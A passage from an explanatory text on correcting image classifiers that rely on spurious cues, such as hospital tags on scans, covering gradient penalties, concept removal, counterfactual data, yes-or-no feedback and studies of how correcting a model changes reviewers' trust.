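The first term is the ordinary prediction error. For each scan, *yₙₖ* is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and *ŷₙₖ* is the probability the model gives class *k*. A scan of an ill patient adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gives a 90% chance of illness, and 2.3 if it gives a 10% chance.

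The middle term penalises wrong reasons. It contains the input gradient, which here is the sensitivity of the model's log-probabilities to pixel *i*. Multiplying by *Aₙᵢ* removes every pixel the reviewer did not mark, so the penalty applies only to sensitivity inside the marked region. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights. The constant λ₁ sets the weight of the penalty for wrong reasons relative to the penalty for wrong answers. Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, which made the two terms similar in size.

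They considered rewarding large gradients in the relevant regions instead, but a model that is confident for good reasons can have small gradients there too. The loss therefore discourages the model from using the tag but doesn't direct it to the lungs.

Ross and colleagues tested the effect of corrections using a toy dataset of five-by-five grids of coloured pixels. In one class, the four corners shared a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differed. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule was enough to sort the pictures, and the network always learned the corner rule. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, the network switched to the top-row rule. This required marking about 1,000 pictures, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included marked examples.

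Ross and colleagues also tested handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without the penalty, the network scored 55% on the test, compared with 96% when trained and tested on digits without squares. They report that the penalty overcame the problem. In both experiments they knew exactly where the misleading pixels were, whereas a reviewer outside the laboratory would first have to find them.

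A small gradient also does not prove that the model ignores the tag. A network might give the same output when the tag is slightly lighter or darker, which makes the gradient zero, and still change its diagnosis when someone removes the tag. A more direct check is to add or remove the tag and count the changed predictions, as the spurious score does.

### A clean heatmap and the same failure

In the toy pictures, the rule that the network fell back on was as good as the one it gave up. A hospital's data may offer a worse alternative. Suppose that most ill patients at the invented hospital come through an emergency ward whose scanner produces brighter images. A simple linear model uses three cues, each recorded as +1 or −1:

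score = w₁ · tag + w₂ · brightness + w₃ · lung shadow

The model classifies a patient as ill if the score is positive. Half the patients are ill. The tag matches the diagnosis on 95% of scans, brightness on 90% and the lung shadow on 80%. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the cues vary independently. To keep the arithmetic simple, training minimises the average squared error plus λ · w₁². In a linear model, the gradient of the score with respect to the tag is w₁, so λ · w₁² is a simple version of the penalty above.

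The new hospital in the last column uses no tags, and its only scanner produces dark images.

| Training | Tag weight | Brightness weight | Lung weight | Accuracy, old hospital | Accuracy, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 95% | 50% |
| Tag penalty, λ = 1 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 90% | 50% |
| Tag penalty, λ = 100 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 90% | 50% |
| Tag and brightness both removed | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 80% | 80% |

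With the strong penalty, the tag has practically no weight, and a heatmap would show nothing over it. The lungs count for more than before, but brightness outweighs them on every scan. The reviewer sees nothing highlighted in the corner and a small loss of accuracy, which they may accept as the result of removing a shortcut. At the new hospital, the corrected model classifies everyone as healthy, as the old one did.

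Removing brightness as well would solve the problem, but the reviewer would first have to suspect that brightness matters. In a real image, brightness also affects every pixel, so a reviewer can't mark it as a region without marking the lungs too. The heatmap might highlight the lungs and make the model's output look like a proper diagnosis.

Ross and colleagues offer a partial solution for reviewers who do not know which features to mark. Their program trains a model, marks the pixels with the largest gradients, trains another model that must avoid them, and repeats this until accuracy falls. On the toy pictures, it found both rules without any human marks. A reviewer could then compare several accurate models that rely on different features, which is easier than judging one heatmap. An expert still has to decide which model relies on the right features.

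### Removing a concept and retraining

The same substitution happened in the image classifiers studied in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*. A concept bottleneck model scores a picture on a list of concepts, such as "hooked seabird beak" or "forest", and then calculates the class from those scores. A reviewer can delete a concept by setting its weight to zero.

Six computer-science students each reviewed two kinds of model on two datasets, Waterbirds and MetaShift (cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors). One model was PIP-Net, whose concepts are recurring patches of the training pictures, and the other was a post-hoc concept bottleneck, which uses named concepts. The students were told to look for spurious concepts, so the study tests the correction, not blinded detection. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

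| Worst-group accuracy (%) | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, cats and dogs | Named concepts, birds | Named concepts, cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 | 52.4 | 25.8 | 84.5 |
| Marked concepts removed | 74.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 73.9 |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 84.4 |
| Removed, then CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 | 51.9 | 89.3 |

Deleting concepts helped PIP-Net a little but harmed the models with named concepts. PIP-Net has 100 to 200 concepts, so it has more left to use after deletions than the others, which have only 10 to 30. Ordinary retraining then brought back the reliance on backgrounds through different concepts. The original bird model had used "forest" and "tree" to recognise landbirds, and the retrained one used "bamboo". For waterbirds, "water" replaced "harbor" and "lake".

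CBDebug, the study's own method, also changes the data. It scores every training picture on the deleted concepts and gives more weight to pictures in which those concepts point to the wrong class. To find the weights, it shuffles the labels, which breaks any link between concepts and classes, and trains a classifier to tell shuffled pairs of concept scores and labels from real ones. If the classifier gives a picture's pair a probability *η* of being shuffled, the picture's weight is

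u = η ÷ (1 − η).

At the tag hospital, 475 of the 1,000 scans are of ill patients with a tag. Shuffling would leave about 250 such scans, so each gets a weight of 250 ÷ 475, or 0.53. Only 25 scans are of healthy patients with a tag, so each gets a weight of 10. Both groups then have a total weight of 250, and the tag no longer predicts illness. CBDebug also pastes or blends pictures of the deleted concepts into low-weight training pictures without changing their labels.

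Reweighting worked better than deletion or ordinary retraining in all four cases, and average accuracy also rose by 0.5 to 10 percentage points. Afterwards, the bird model's leading concepts were parts of birds. The reweighting probably weakened "bamboo" too, because pictures with bamboo would tend to score highly on "forest". It would not help with the scanner in the linear example, because brightness varies independently of the tag among patients with the same diagnosis.

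The outcome also depended on the reviewer and the training run. Pairs of students who reviewed the same PIP-Net model agreed on 98% of concepts for birds and 82% for cats and dogs. With named concepts, agreement was 51% and 45%. The 51.9% in the table is an average across six sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points. At that average, the corrected model still misclassifies nearly half of its worst group.

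### Adding examples in which the cue misleads

Another way to weaken a shortcut is to give the model new examples that contradict it. CAIPI, which Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting introduced in 2019, shows the reviewer a prediction with its explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the reviewer marks that part. CAIPI then adds copies of the example to the training data, with the marked part altered and the label unchanged.

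Suppose the reviewer does this for all 1,000 scans at the tag hospital, and the program makes one copy of each, adding the tag if it was missing and removing it if it was present. The tag matches the diagnosis on 950 of the originals and 50 of the copies. That is half of the 2,000 scans, so the tag no longer helps predict the diagnosis. Unlike the gradient penalty, this method works with any kind of model. But each copy is as bright as its original, so brightness still matches the diagnosis on 90% of scans.

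Editing real photographs convincingly takes more work than swapping a tag. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) describes SPIRE, a method for correcting models that rely on spurious patterns, such as a model that uses the presence of a person to detect a tennis racket. SPIRE creates counterfactual images by adding an object to a photograph or removing one, and it normally needs to know which pixels the object covers. A dataset of skin lesions did not mark the pixels covered by coloured stickers in its pictures, so the researchers used other models to produce rough annotations.

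DASH, a visual analytics system that Bum Chul Kwon and colleagues presented in 2022, lets reviewers make this kind of correction through a steering interface. The reviewer looks for a feature that is spuriously correlated with a class, and an image-translation model generates synthetic pictures that break the correlation. The reviewer then supervises the retraining. However, if the generator leaves a faint trace mostly on pictures of one class, the model can learn to associate that trace with the class.

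These methods can help where reweighting cannot. *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (2024) notes that reweighting is difficult when a training set lacks examples without the spurious feature. If every ill patient had a tag and no healthy patient did, a developer would have no scans that break this pattern to give more weight to, and would have to make or collect some.

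### Drawing on heatmaps

Reviewers can also correct the heatmap itself. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) presents DeepFuse, which groups heatmaps by the objects they cover so that the reviewer can pick out the unreasonable ones. For each of these, DeepFuse suggests an outline around the proper object, which the reviewer accepts or redraws. The network then trains further with a penalty for heatmaps that depart from the outlines, which mark both the regions it should use and those it should ignore.

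Twelve people who had built image networks used DeepFuse on a classifier that labelled people in photographs as male or female. Sun and colleagues had pasted a green star onto a third of the male training photographs. The star appeared only on female photographs in the validation set, which the participants corrected, and in the test set. Participants spent about 25 minutes on their corrections.

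| Model | Test accuracy | Heatmap overlap with the person (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6% | 0.12 |
| Trained further without heatmap feedback | 79.0% | 0.26 |
| Trained further with feedback (average of 12) | 82.95% | 0.39 |

All twelve corrected models beat the model without feedback, but by only four points on average. The other 31 points of improvement came from further training that didn't use anything the participants had drawn.

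The design of the test may explain much of that gain. A model that switched from the shortcut "star means male" to "star means female" would do very well on these test photographs. The retrained models could have learned the reversed shortcut if the further training used the validation photographs, which were the ones with outlines. Both models also beat the original model's 74% on photographs without stars. They may have become better at the task, or they may have started to use the star in reverse. A test with stars on the male photographs would have distinguished these explanations. Sun and colleagues did not report worst-group accuracy.

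### Answering yes or no

Drawing outlines takes time, so some researchers ask reviewers only whether the model looked at the right thing. Earlier methods of this kind needed an answer for every training picture, but *SLIM* (Xuan, Deng and colleagues, 2024) needs answers for fewer than 3% of them. Two of the SLIM researchers had also worked on AttributionScanner, which uses a similar map of the pictures.

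SLIM divides the map into clusters and selects the picture nearest the centre of each. People see each selected picture's heatmap and say whether the highlighted region is part of the object. SLIM extends their answers to neighbouring pictures and discards the pictures for which the model probably relied on the wrong region. It then selects a small training set from the rest, with balanced combinations of objects and backgrounds, and trains a model on it.

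The table compares the results with those of GDRO, a method that requires each training picture to be labelled with the spurious feature it contains. Average accuracy is in brackets.

| Dataset | Yes-or-no answers | Original | After SLIM | After GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (Waterbirds) | 120 | 62.6 (97.3) | 89.1 (91.7) | 89.9 (92.6) |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | 200 | 47.7 (94.9) | 89.4 (90.1) | 88.9 (93.9) |
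| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 120 | 56.7 (79.0) | 79.1 (88.5) | 66.8 (80.5) |

This is the strongest evidence here that a small amount of human feedback can repair a model, because worst-group accuracy does not depend on heatmaps. Average accuracy fell on birds and hair, as expected when a model stops using a cue that usually works. Worst-group accuracy on birds was lower, at 78.2%, with 60 answers instead of 120, and 180 answers brought no gain over 120.

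Online workers gave the answers, except for the skin lesions, where Xuan and colleagues worked with domain experts. A worker only has to see that the highlighted region is not on the bird. Because they don't need to know that water predicts waterbirds, their feedback could correct a shortcut that nobody has named. This feedback is also easier to give consistently. In a separate trial with 60 workers per task, answers to the heatmap question on birds matched the most common answer 95% of the time, compared with 82% when other workers chose a description of the background instead.

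SLIM works only if the shortcut is in a different part of the image from the object. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it overlooks features such as colour and lighting. SLIM would therefore miss a scanner that brightens the whole image, as the tag penalty did in the linear example.

### Reviewers who repeat what the data told them

Reviewers usually see the training data, or a model's summary of them, before they give feedback, which is supposed to add something that the data lack. If a small dataset contains an accidental pattern, the display shows it, and the reviewer half believes it and confirms it. The system then counts the confirmation as new evidence, which increases the model's confidence in the pattern.

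Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, tested a remedy with 48 students and researchers, three of whom they later excluded. The model predicted star ratings from the words in reviews of kitchen products. It had 824 possible keywords and only 500 training reviews, so accidental patterns were likely. Participants used sliders to rate how likely each of 70 keywords was to matter. The sliders started at zero for 23 participants and at the model's own estimates for the other 22.

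The remedy assumes that a reviewer combines the displayed estimate with their own knowledge according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The system can then divide the display back out:

reviewer's own odds = odds in the answer ÷ odds on the display.

Suppose the display shows 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and the reviewer answers 90%, or 9 to 1. The system divides the reviewer's odds by the displayed odds and treats the result, 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 to 1, as the evidence from that answer. If the reviewer answers 80%, the result is 1 to 1 and the answer adds no evidence.

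| Condition | Mean squared error on new reviews |
|---|---|
| No human feedback | 1.835 |
| Feedback, estimates hidden | 1.749 |
| Feedback, estimates shown | 1.744 |
| Feedback, estimates shown and divided out | 1.705 |

The remedy reduced the error for all 22 people who had seen the estimates. Their answers had a correlation of 0.46 with the estimates, compared with 0.33 for people who had not seen them. The remedy reduced the 0.46 correlation to about zero. The error fell more, on average, among the 12 who said they had taken the estimates into account.

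The experiment shows that discounting the estimates helps once people have seen them. It does not show that displaying the estimates did harm, since the error was about the same whether people saw them or not. The assumption about Bayes' rule is also doubtful, as Daee and colleagues admit. For the word "best", the display showed 89% and people answered 90% on average, which the system would treat as almost no information. People who saw no estimate answered 80%, so they knew something about the word. For the formula to recover that knowledge, people who saw the display would have had to answer 97%.

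This remedy only partly solves the problem with the tag. If the display presents the tag as important and a tired reviewer agrees, the system will not count the agreement as extra evidence. But the tag's link with illness is not an accident of a small sample, and more data from the same hospital would confirm it. The model therefore keeps using the tag until someone objects.

### Corrections from a vision-language model

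Software can now make some of the reviewer's marks. *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, to turn one written description per class into marks on hundreds of images. An expert writes a short description of how to recognise, say, an arthritic knee. The program computes a heatmap for each selected X-ray and divides it into regions. The vision-language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, compares the regions with the description and explains which ones are irrelevant. A second step turns this explanation into a yes or no for each region. The rejected regions become the marks *A* in the loss from Ross and colleagues, and the small model trains further on that loss.

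The program selects the images on which the small model is most confident, on the theory that shortcuts are easy to learn and lead to confident predictions. In a set of knee X-rays with hospital tags, 56% of the selected images had a tag, compared with 25% of randomly chosen images and only 2% of those on which the model was least confident. Reviewers who look mainly at uncertain cases might therefore rarely see the tag.

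In the training data, tags appeared on half of the images of healthy knees and 2.5% of the images of arthritic ones. The correction raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points over seven runs, without lowering overall accuracy. It also raised worst-group accuracy on skin lesions with coloured bandages. Training on equal numbers from each group raised worst-group accuracy on the knee images even more, but it reduced overall accuracy and required someone to record which images had tags.

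The choice of vision-language model mattered. When GPT-4o rejected a region of a knee X-ray, the region contained part of a tag 87% of the time. The figure was 42% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, with a 9-point gain in worst-group accuracy, and 100% for the newer GPT-5, with a 20-point gain. These percentages do not count tags that the model failed to reject.

Language models can judge named concepts too. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* used GPT-3.5-turbo in place of the students to mark spurious concepts. Worst-group accuracy on birds after CBDebug was 58.3% with GPT-3.5-turbo's marks and 51.9% with the students', although results varied too much between runs to establish that GPT-3.5-turbo was better. But the prompt already contained the decisive judgement, because it defined a concept as spurious if it was not a physical attribute of the object and might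 correlate with the label through bias in the data.

Koebler and colleagues also asked 18 people with a background in data science to check the results. The participants agreed with the choice of which regions were irrelevant in 88% of cases and with the written reasoning in 87%. In 86% of cases, the heatmaps fitted their expectations better after the correction. This heatmap result is weaker evidence than the gain in worst-group accuracy, because the training had penalised sensitivity in regions that looked irrelevant. The participants were checking an existing correction, which is easier than finding the defect.

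The expert still has to decide what counts as relevant, and Koebler and colleagues note that some experts recognise a disease by intuition and would struggle to write the description. In their knee dataset, GPT-4o could not identify which part of the joint mattered, so it rejected only the tags. In their skin dataset, it rejected everything outside the lesion, including shadows and reflections that nobody had mentioned. This removes unknown shortcuts along with known ones, but it would also remove any medical information in the surrounding skin, so a dermatologist has to judge whether there is any.

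The reviewer's marks also enter the same loss as before, so a model corrected this way can still switch from relying on the tag to relying on the scanner's brightness. Checking for this requires testing the model on scans from a hospital with different equipment.

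## What correcting a model does to the reviewer's trust

The reviewer who corrects a model often also decides whether to deploy it, and correcting it may have changed how much they trust it. Having some control over the model may make them more confident in it than the correction justifies. But they have also spent their time handling its mistakes, and may remember those better than its successes.

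### Control and memorable mistakes

The best-known evidence that people are more accepting of an algorithm when they have some control over it comes from forecasting. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) studied people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecasts better than they do. Participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that experts had built. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even when the researchers severely restricted the changes they could make.

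These experiments measured reliance, and the extra reliance was justified because people who could modify the forecasts performed better as a result. Participants changed individual forecasts but not the algorithm. The finding would be a warning about steering if being able to modify outputs also made people rely more on an unreliable model. For example, a doctor who can overrule the tag model on a few scans might accept it more readily, even though it still uses the tag on all the others.

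In studies of human teams, members trusted a leader more if the leader considered their views and less if the leader ignored them. By analogy, reviewers should trust a model more if it improves after their corrections and less if it doesn't. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) tested this prediction in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*.

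### Correcting a face detector

Their 153 participants, all online workers, looked at 90 photographs in three rounds of 30. Boxes marked the faces that an AI system had supposedly detected, but the researchers had placed them by hand to control the mistakes. Everyone saw 18 photographs with a mistake, either a box around something that was not a face or a face without a box. For some participants, the system's apparent accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90% over the three rounds. For others it fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%.

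About half of the participants corrected the mistakes by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told them the system would learn from their corrections and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly did so. The others only marked each photograph as right or wrong, and believed their answers would go to the researchers at the end.

People who corrected the boxes gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy and trusted it less. The researchers measured trust by asking how far people agreed with three statements, such as "The system performs reliably." The effect on trust was modest, with correcting accounting for about 5% of the variation. The effect did not depend on whether the system improved, which contradicts the prediction based on human teams.

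Participants noticed the changes in accuracy, rating the system's progress highest when accuracy rose and lowest when it fell, but their trust at the end did not differ significantly. Similar trust may be a fair judgement of the whole session, since everyone saw the same number of mistakes. But a decision to deploy concerns the model as it is after the last correction, when one version was right 90% of the time and another 70%.

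Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting a mistake takes effort, which makes the mistake more memorable. They also suggest that people may have found the work inconvenient. They did not test what anyone remembered. The groups also differed in more than whether they made corrections, because only those who corrected the boxes believed the system was learning from them.

### A repeat with mixed results

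In a later experiment, the same researchers separated correcting the model from believing that it was updating. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) used the same face detector with 107 people and kept its accuracy at 80% in every round. Some participants corrected the boxes and others only judged them, and each group included people who believed the system was updating and people who did not.

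The belief had no significant effect on any measure, possibly because it was too weak. People who had heard about the updates agreed only slightly that the system used their feedback correctly (4.71 out of 7). The table shows how people who corrected the boxes differed from people who only judged them.

| Measure | 2020 (153 people) | 2026 (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Lower | No significant difference |
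| Estimated accuracy | Lower | No significant difference (p = 0.050) |
| Perceived change over the rounds | No significant difference | More negative |

In the abstract of their 2026 paper, Honeycutt and colleagues write that correcting a model lowered both trust in it and its perceived accuracy. Their new analysis found no significant effect on either, though the result for accuracy was borderline. The only significant effect was on perceived change, where the 2020 study had found none. The evidence for the claim about trust therefore comes only from the 2020 study.

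The effect may still exist despite the 2026 result, because by a rough calculation an experiment with 107 people would miss an effect as large as the 2020 one about a third of the time. The two experiments are also not independent, because the researchers reused the 2020 data for two of the four groups. The significant differences all suggest that correcting a model makes people judge it more harshly, but no measure showed this in both analyses.

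Whether or not they corrected anything, participants also thought the system was less accurate in the third round than in the first, although its accuracy had not changed.

### A constant model that seemed to improve

In two further experiments, Honeycutt and colleagues replaced the photographs with passages from history and computer-science textbooks. A classifier predicted the subject of each passage and highlighted the five words that contributed most to its prediction. One group reviewed the predictions without expecting the classifier to change. A second group corrected wrong predictions and rated the highlighted words. A third group did the same and also edited the list of words to show which ones should matter.

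The third group's task resembles explanatory interactive learning, except that the classifier never used the edits. Its accuracy was 80% in all three rounds, but participants in every group thought it was becoming more accurate. This happened with 144 online workers, who saw the passages in a fixed order, and again with 94 university students, who saw them in varied orders. The students also rated the highlighted words as more relevant in the third round than in the first. Correcting had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy in either experiment.

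The researchers propose that faces and words differ because judging words is more subjective. A box is either on a face or not, so each mistake is obvious. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best identify a history book, so they may gradually come to accept the classifier's choices. If this is right, a reviewer who examines many explanations may start to find them sensible just because they have become familiar.

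The experiments do not establish this, because the two tasks differed in several ways. For instance, the textbook classifier gave reasons for its predictions, while the face detector only showed where it had found a face. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity directly. Correcting the model also cannot have caused the apparent improvement, since people who gave no feedback saw it too. To test whether the explanations were responsible, experimenters could show the same predictions with and without highlighted words.

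The passages may have caused part of the effect. When everyone read them in the same order, the round accounted for about 17% of the variation in estimated accuracy, compared with 4.5% when the order varied. Easier or more convincing passages near the end could explain some of that difference, though the two experiments also recruited different kinds of people.

### Three reversed words

The researchers planted a defect in the textbook classifier, a Naive Bayes model that treats each word as separate evidence for one subject or the other. They took three words that strongly indicated computer science, "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", and swapped their values so that the words counted as evidence for history.

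The display could reveal this defect, for example by highlighting "hardware" in a passage about computers that the classifier had labelled as history. People in the third group could also remove the word from the list. Their edits would have shown how many of them rejected it, but Honeycutt and colleagues do not report this, or whether anyone mentioned the three words. They averaged the relevance ratings over each round, which would have hidden low ratings for these words.

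Average trust is hard to interpret without that count. A participant who noticed that "hardware" counted towards history had a good reason to trust the classifier less, while one who missed it lacked that reason. If correcting the model made those who noticed more suspicious and everyone else more confident, the average could stay the same. Comparing the trust of people who removed the words with that of people who left them in would have tested whether trust depended on what reviewers found.

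Even a good result would have been only partly reassuring about reviewers' ability to catch spurious features. The reversed words pushed the classifier towards wrong answers, so reviewers could use its mistakes as a clue. The hospital tag gives the right answer on 95% of scans, so a model that relied on it would make few mistakes for reviewers to notice.

### Trusting the model people expect to get

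Correcting a model can also raise trust. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) asked people to imagine sorting their boss's emails with a classifier that separated hockey messages from baseball messages. They ran two experiments with 180 people each, one using a classifier trained on only 16 emails (76.5% accurate) and the other using one trained on 200 (94.4% accurate).

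Half of the participants saw the three words that most influenced each prediction. Some participants gave no feedback, some confirmed or corrected the predictions, and some named three words that the classifier should use. The researchers told everyone who gave feedback that the classifier would learn from it once they had reviewed all 20 emails.

People who gave the weak classifier either kind of feedback trusted it more and were less frustrated than people who gave none. Seeing explanations lowered trust and raised frustration, because the explanations exposed the classifier's poor reasoning. When asked to explain how frustrated they felt, 81% of people who had seen explanations described the classifier as not good enough, compared with 26% of those who had not.

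With the strong classifier, neither feedback nor explanations had a clear effect alone. But people who had to name useful words without seeing the classifier's own words trusted it less than people who neither named words nor saw the classifier's. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that users may not want to give detailed feedback if they can't see why the classifier needs it.

The higher trust in the weak classifier may not contradict the 2020 face-detector result, because the two studies asked about different things. Participants in the face-detector study rated a system after working with it for three rounds. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked whether people would trust the classifier to sort emails in future, and those who had given feedback expected it to have improved by then. People who named useful words for the weak classifier rated its current accuracy lower than people who gave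 no feedback, so their higher trust may have been in the improved classifier they expected.

Many people were confident that their feedback would work. The researchers showed them an email that the weak classifier had mislabelled and asked how the classifier would label it now. The table gives the share who expected the correct label.

| | No feedback | Corrected predictions | Named useful words |
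|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 63% | 80% | 90% |
| With explanations | 43% | 86% | 73% |

No participant had seen a corrected classifier when they answered. Over half of those who had given no feedback also expected the mistake to disappear, and several said that such systems learn by themselves. Only 13% of this group recognised that the classifier had nothing to learn from.

Participants who gave feedback were right to be somewhat optimistic. When the researchers later applied the feedback to the weak classifier, its average accuracy rose to 83.6% with corrected predictions and 86.2% with useful words. The strong classifier gained only 0.7 and 1.4 percentage points, respectively. But participants could not have known this, and would presumably have been as hopeful if the retraining had failed.

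This is the clearest sign in these studies that giving feedback can produce confidence before there is evidence for it. A reviewer who marks the hospital tag as irrelevant, presses "retrain" and then approves the model straight away is likewise assuming that the retraining worked, when the model may have switched to using the scanner's brightness.

### Healthcare experts and a diabetes model

Two experiments with a diabetes model used real retraining, so participants could see what their changes did. In both, participants steered the model by editing its training data, drawn from the medical records of women tested for type 2 diabetes. They could manually remove variables or limit which patients to include. They could also let software correct problems it had detected, such as extreme values or a shortage of diabetic patients.

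In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) gave 70 healthcare experts 15 minutes to make a model as accurate as possible, each using one of three dashboards that described the data, the model, or both. Of the 18 people with the combined dashboard, 16 improved the model's accuracy, and this group achieved significantly higher accuracy than the other two. Trust did not differ between the three groups, but the researchers measured it only after the task, and everyone had steered the model, so the experiment could not show whether steering changed trust.

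In interviews with 30 other healthcare experts, 12 indicated that changing the data improved their understanding of the system and their trust in it. One, who had removed extreme values from the data, said, "I trust the system better now as there are no extreme values". Removing them makes the charts tidier, but it does not show that the model will be right about new patients, and some extreme readings may belong to people who are seriously ill. Of the ten interviewees who had only the model dashboard, six worried that their own wrong changes could lead to poor predictions.

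Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) measured trust before and after steering in the follow-up, *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*. They assigned 37 healthcare experts to manual steering and 37 to automated steering. The experts had 10 minutes to edit the data and could retrain the model as often as they liked.

| | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| People who improved the model's accuracy | 84% | 67% |
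| Average share of attempts that improved it | 71% | 51% |
| Change in trust | Not significant | Not significant |
| Correlation between final accuracy and trust | 0.21 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) |

Trust rose slightly in both groups, and the change did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.896), although the manual group had more control, did more of the work and got better results. People who built more accurate models did not trust them significantly more, but with only 37 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate correlation. It also had no group that studied the dashboard without steering, so it compares two kinds of control and does not show how having control affects trust.

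The improvements in accuracy are encouraging, but people who make several attempts are more likely to raise the score at least once by luck. If random changes to the data raised the score half the time, about 88% of people (1 − 0.5³) would see a higher score at least once in three attempts. The manual group raised the score in 71% of attempts, more than the assumed 50%, while the automated group did so in almost exactly half. Nobody measured how often random changes would have helped, so it is unclear how much of either group's success came from medical knowledge.

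The researchers had not planted a spurious feature, and higher accuracy also does not show that anyone removed one. At the hospital with the tags, removing them would lower accuracy, so a reviewer told to maximise accuracy would probably undo the correction.

Some participants based their trust on the dashboard's data quality score. One explained, "The data quality score gives me more confidence to trust the predictions." The score in Bhattacharya and colleagues' 2024 design reflects problems such as outliers, duplicates and unequal numbers of patients in each class. The tag hospital's data could score well on all of these. Half of its patients are ill, half of its scans have a tag, and no single scan looks unusual.

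### When people see the mistakes

Trust can also affect a reviewer's corrections. A reviewer who sees several good explanations early on may accept later ones too easily, and the model will then learn from those approvals. Psychologists call this an order effect.

In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) looked for order effects in two experiments with a total of 713 people. Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each with one face and a box that supposedly showed which part of the picture the model had used. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves, some exactly on the face and others partly or completely off it.

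In one experiment, 359 people reviewed 40 photographs, and 60% of the model's boxes were right. Most of the mistakes came early for some people and late for others. In the other experiment, 354 people reviewed two sets of 40 photographs and believed the model had been updated in between. The boxes in the first set were right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group, and the second set was the same for everyone.

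The order in which people saw the model's mistakes made little difference. In the single-session experiment, people who had seen many mistakes early were slightly more likely to move a wrong box on a difficult photograph. Their final box overlapped the model's wrong one by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other groups. They rated the model's accuracy and trustworthiness almost the same as everyone else did, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the effect. After the supposed update, people's agreement with the model did not depend on how good it had been before.

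Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a serious obstacle to correcting explanations. The quality of the corrections deserves more attention than they give it. They scored each answer by the share of the correct box that the participant's final box covered. When the model's box was wrong, the average was 0.69 in both experiments. When it was right, the average was 0.80 in the single-session experiment and 0.84 in the second set of the other experiment. People who confirmed a correct box scored 1, so the averages of 0.80 and 0.84 mean that some people moved correct boxes to worse positions.

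Whether such corrections help depends on how good the original explanations were. In the single-session experiment, the wrong boxes covered an average of 12.5% of the correct area before correction. This table applies the same scores, 0.69 and 0.80, to models with different shares of correct boxes. Only the first row describes the experiment.

| Boxes right at the start | Average coverage before corrections | After corrections |
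|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 95% | 0.96 | 0.79 |

Above about 74%, these reviewers would do more harm than good. The blur and the time limit made the task unusually hard, and reviewers did much better on the easier photographs. When the model had been right on those, their final boxes covered 92% of the area. Still, a system that learns from every correction would also learn from the unnecessary ones, which become more common as the model improves.

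The instructions also told participants that the box should enclose the face, so they knew what a correct explanation looked like. A reviewer told just as clearly to expect a highlight on the lungs could reject a heatmap that highlighted a hospital tag without knowing why it did. The same reviewer would approve a heatmap that covered the lungs only because the whole scan was bright. The high scores therefore show that people can apply a standard they have been given, but not how well they would judge an explanation without such a standard.

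An earlier study, *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), found stronger order effects. People who saw the model's weaknesses early relied more on themselves and made significantly fewer errors, but they also underestimated the model. People who saw its strengths first tended to rely on it too much. Pesenti and colleagues point out that these participants chose which cases to inspect and could not correct the model's outputs, unlike people in a typical explanatory interactive learning session.

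Many steering interfaces combine features of both experiments. A reviewer using AttributionScanner can mark a group of pictures as spurious, but also chooses which groups to open. First impressions may therefore matter more than they did with Pesenti and colleagues' boxes, and a model that relies on a spurious feature tends to look accurate at first. The model is right on 95% of scans at the tag hospital, so a reviewer who opens ten at random has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing no mistakes.

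## Tests and designs that make review more dependable

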